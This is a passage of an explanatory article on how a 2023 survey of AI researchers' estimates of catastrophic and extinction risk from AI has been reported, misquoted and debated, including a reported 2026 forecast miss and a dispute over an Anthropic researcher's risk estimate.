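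Two surveys that didn't ask for probabilities had mixed results. In 2022, 64 percent of 327 researchers in computational linguistics disagreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This may not conflict with the 58 percent figure, since a person can think something has a 5 percent chance and still not call it plausible. In 2023, 72 percent of 216 computer science professors said they were optimistic about where AI would end up, close to the 68 percent of AI Impacts' respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad.

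### Newer figures

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and in October 2025 described the results as "coming soon". Manifold's prediction market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) depends on those results, and its creator was still waiting for them in March 2026. The 58 percent figure therefore dates from October 2023 and may no longer describe what researchers think.

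Opinion may have moved since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). In 2023, AI Impacts had asked 675 of its respondents what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five percent chose a slower pace and 38 percent a faster one. The two surveys put different questions to different people, so the gap between them doesn't measure a change in opinion. A wish to slow down can also come from worries about jobs or misinformation as easily as from a fear of extinction.

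## How the figure is quoted and argued over

Most people who know the 58 percent figure learned of it from a news story, and the stories published in January 2024 described the same preprint quite differently. Some outlets overstated how worried researchers were, and others understated it.

### What outlets made of the same data

The Independent's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct* reported that 48 percent of researchers saw a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The correct figure is almost 58 percent, so the error turned a majority into a minority. The 48 percent probably comes from the preprint's abstract, where it is the share of optimists (those who thought good outcomes more likely) who gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance. The article also reports that 68.3 percent of researchers were optimists in this sense, a figure from the same sentence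 of the abstract.

The technology site Decrypt wrote that "only around 5%" saw a high chance of such an outcome. The 5 percent is the probability the middle respondent gave, but Decrypt treated it as a share of respondents, a mistake AI Impacts had warned against the year before. The survey doesn't define a "high" chance, but about one in ten respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of 25 percent or more.

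Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reduced thousands of answers to a single 5 percent chance that AI becomes "uncontrollable" and wipes out humanity. That wrongly ties the number to loss of control. The version of the extinction question about loss of control had a median of 10 percent, and the 5 percent comes from the versions that don't mention control. Gizmodo also reports that roughly half of the optimists gave extinction a "non-zero" possibility, but about half actually gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

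Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority saw a 5 percent chance that AI "could pose an existential threat". This is weaker than what the respondents wrote down, because a threat is only a possibility and they gave 5 percent or more to the bad outcome itself. Semafor also reported that nearly 58 percent agreed AI could trigger catastrophic consequences. That figure is too low, because someone who answered 1 percent also thinks it could. At least 64 percent of respondents gave the worst outcome some probability.

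The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) is the most accurate of these accounts. It kept both the "or greater" and the condition that AI must first become smarter than humans, although it narrowed "extremely bad" to an "extinction-level event". Its dates were less accurate. It gave 2047 as the year by which AI would have an even chance of outperforming humans on all 39 tasks in the survey, but that year comes from the separate question about HLMI. It also listed wiring a new house among the tasks that researchers expected AI to manage within a decade, although they forecast 17 years.

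Even the journal paper has a mistake of this kind. Grace and colleagues write that between 41 and 51 percent of respondents estimated a "greater than 10%" chance of extinction or disempowerment, but they label the same numbers "10% or higher" in their chart. The chart must be right, because the median answer to the loss-of-control version was 10 percent, which would be impossible if 51 percent had answered more than 10.

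### Choosing a statistic

A writer who makes none of these mistakes still has to decide which result to quote. All of the following are accurate:

| Result | Where it comes from | An argument it suits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 58% gave at least 5% | The outcomes question | Most experts see a real danger |
| 38% to 51% gave at least 10% | The outcomes question and the three extinction questions | Many experts see a large danger |
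| Median of 5% | The outcomes question and two of the extinction questions | The typical expert sees a small danger |
| Mean of 14.4% within 100 years | One version of the extinction question | Experts expect a one-in-seven risk this century |
| 68% think good outcomes likelier than bad | The outcomes question | Experts are optimists |
| 55% blame concerns about future AI risks largely on misunderstanding | A separate question to 671 respondents | The public has been misled |

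The third and fourth rows overlap because the question that produced the mean of 14.4 percent also had a median of 5 percent. A campaigner can therefore cite a figure almost three times as high as a sceptic's from the same 655 answers.

The last row, on misunderstandings of AI research, has had much less attention than the first. AI Impacts asked to what extent such misunderstandings explain people's concerns about future risks from AI. Eleven percent of those who answered chose "almost entirely" and 44 percent "to a large extent". Someone arguing that researchers think the alarm is overdone could quote this as fairly as others quote the 58 percent. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can see a 5 percent risk and still think that most worried people misunderstand the research. In the same survey, 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.

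People who use the survey to argue for policy tend to choose the higher numbers. A 2025 proposal for an international AI treaty cites the 38 percent figure and includes the assumption of HLMI. A review of AI risks from the same year cites the 14.4 percent mean. Neither misreports the survey, but a reader who sees only the mean can't tell that half of the respondents answered 5 percent or less.

One of the best-known uses of such a figure predates the 58 percent claim. In 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, told audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. They asked whether anyone would board a plane if half of its engineers gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing. Their number came from the 2022 survey's question about loss of control, and only 162 people answered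 that question. Harris and Raskin had picked the more alarming of two results, since the median answer to the more general question about extinction was 5 percent.

The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent risk was closer to the data than the small sample suggests. In 2022, 559 people answered the outcomes question, and 48 percent of them gave the worst outcome at least a 10 percent chance. That share fell to 38 percent in 2023, so anyone who repeats the claim today has to rely on that year's loss-of-control question, where the share was 51 percent.

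The comparison to a plane is the weaker part of the argument, because aircraft engineers can base an estimate on test flights and decades of crash records, and AI researchers have nothing similar for human extinction.

The figure also appears alongside arguments it doesn't support. Semafor followed its summary of the survey with three commentaries. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits had argued in July 2023, three months before the survey began, that AI was more likely to erode human skills than to cause a catastrophe. An editorial in *Nature* called talk of existential risk unconstructive, and two campaigners wanted to slow AI development. Someone could hold any of these views whether 58 percent of researchers or only 20 percent saw a 5 percent risk.

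### What such guesses are worth

Grace told New Scientist, in a remark the Washington Examiner reprinted, that the "general belief in a non-minuscule risk" was much more telling than the exact percentage. In a 2025 piece for AI Impacts, she argued that researchers' guesses are worth listening to even if they are probably not a reliable forecast.

Her first reason is that the survey refutes a common and reassuring assumption, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. This argument is very strong because it requires only that some researchers are worried. About 1,560 published researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, and that is true whatever the people who ignored the invitation think and whether or not the estimates are accurate. But the assumption is an extreme one, and refuting it doesn't establish how much a government should spend or what it should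 forbid.

The second reason is that governments have to guess the size of a technology's benefits and harms when they decide whether to rush it or regulate it. Grace would rather have the stated guesses of many informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the survey, told Scientific American that useful answers require funding for research "to carefully assess each risk and benefit". Grace is closer to this view than their exchange suggests, writing that the best response to the forecasts is often urgent, more dedicated analysis of the problems they outline, rather than action on the exact numbers. The two differ over whether the guesses are worth publishing before anyone has done that analysis. Tim van Erven thinks the guesses do harm in the meantime, as a "smokescreen" that distracts from more urgent problems.

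Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more general case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of past accidents, but no past cases resemble extinction by AI, and there is no accepted theory for calculating the chance. Estimates therefore rely on personal judgment, and nobody can check whether a person is good at judging events that have never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that help across a wide range of risk levels, even if the risk is negligible.

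Grace's second reason works as a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, though she doesn't mention them. Choosing which risks to allow for is also a guess. How much this matters depends on the policy. Requiring companies to report serious accidents is a small burden and makes sense at almost any level of risk. A ban on the most advanced systems is a much larger burden. If the risk is 5 percent and a ban would remove a tenth of it, the ban lowers the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, or 1 in 200. If the risk is 0.38 percent, the median among the superforecasters in Karger's tournament, the same ban lowers it by about 1 in 2,600. Whether the ban is worthwhile may well depend on which figure is right, and the survey can't settle that. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is therefore easiest to follow for policies that impose little burden, where the disagreement over the risk matters least.

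### A forecast that came true early

Émile Torres, the Case Western Reserve researcher who advised against panic in January 2024, objected that AI experts have a poor record of forecasting AI. One of the survey's forecasts can now be used to test that objection.

The survey asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, with around 250 people giving estimates for each. In one task, the AI gets several famous open questions in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and has to "solve one without more input from humans". (The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium problems in 2000.) The task counted as feasible once a leading lab could do it in less than a year if it chose to. In the preprint by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance after 27 years, or in about 2050, and no other task had a later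 date.

OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, on 8 September 2026. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. They proved that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds. The solution came less than three years after the survey and about 24 years before the forecast date.

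The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, a strict reader could object that the agents had some human input, though that input seems unlikely to account for 24 years.

The miss has some limits as evidence. A 50 percent chance by 2050 allows for an earlier success, and the published results don't show how much probability the respondents gave to 2026. This is also only one of 39 tasks, and it stands out because the surprise was so large, so a fair score would cover all of them. Other forecasters were surprised too. On the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), 17 people gave a median of December 2035 for a similar question, though theirs also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

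The surveys contain other signs that the dates are unreliable. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years closer and the forecast for automating every occupation moved 48. Yet the forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016 had moved later. The 2023 forecast also gave even odds of HLMI by 2047, three years before the date for the mathematical problem. That order isn't strictly contradictory, because humans hadn't solved the problem either, but it suggests that respondents thought such problems were beyond even a machine that outperforms people at everything.

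On this task, then, Torres was right, but the researchers had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, whereas people usually suspect AI forecasts of expecting progress too soon.

A bad record on dates is a reason to put less weight on the 5 percent, but it doesn't show whether the figure is too high or too low. Respondents to the outcomes question had to assume that HLMI would exist, with no date given, so someone who was wrong by decades about its arrival could still be right about its effects. Predicting those effects also takes different knowledge, including how companies and governments will behave. If anything, faster progress would raise the risk by leaving less time to make the systems safe. It would also move more of the risk into the next hundred years, the period that one version of the extinction question covers.

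Nobody will be able to score the extinction estimates the way they can score the predictions about mathematics. If humanity still exists in 2123, that will fit estimates of 1 percent and 10 percent almost equally well.

### The dispute of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on the day OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that passed 150 million views.

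Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to make AI systems act as people intend), publicly agreed. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade (Fortune, 2026). Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped the "more than", as the headlines of 2024 had dropped "at least", but Maxwell's summary includes Hubinger's view that current risks are low.

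Other insiders supported the warning. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", and some observers suspected it was marketing because Anthropic was weeks from going public. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, found the replies from Coxon's colleagues more shocking than the resignation and titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

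The coverage relied more on famous individuals than on the 2023 survey. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* set Hubinger's figure beside estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, without mentioning the survey. Another Axios article, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), charted results from a different survey of experts, about harms between 2025 and 2030. Scribner also quoted Hinton, who had given a range of 10 to 20 percent, as saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

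Hubinger's 10 percent and the survey's results measure different things. Hubinger estimated the probability that AI kills everyone within ten years, which depends partly on how soon AI will be capable of it. The 58 percent is a share of 2,704 people, who assumed HLMI would exist and considered a wider range of disasters with no deadline. The survey's closest result is the 41 percent who gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment within a hundred years. Even they may not agree with Hubinger, because someone who spreads a 10 percent risk evenly over the century gives the next decade only about 1 percent.

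Hubinger's job is also a reason both to trust his view and to discount it. People who work on alignment know the problem in detail, but many chose the work because they already thought the danger was serious. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that among AI developers, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In the 2023 survey, researchers with 20 years or more in their field were less likely than the rest to give the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Both observations can be true, because the staff of a company whose founders worry about AI are a very different group from researchers drawn from six publication venues.

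Similar numbers from polls of the public add to the confusion. The SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 poll in which 53 percent of American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The 58 percent of researchers, by contrast, could include people who think there is a 95 percent chance that this won't happen.
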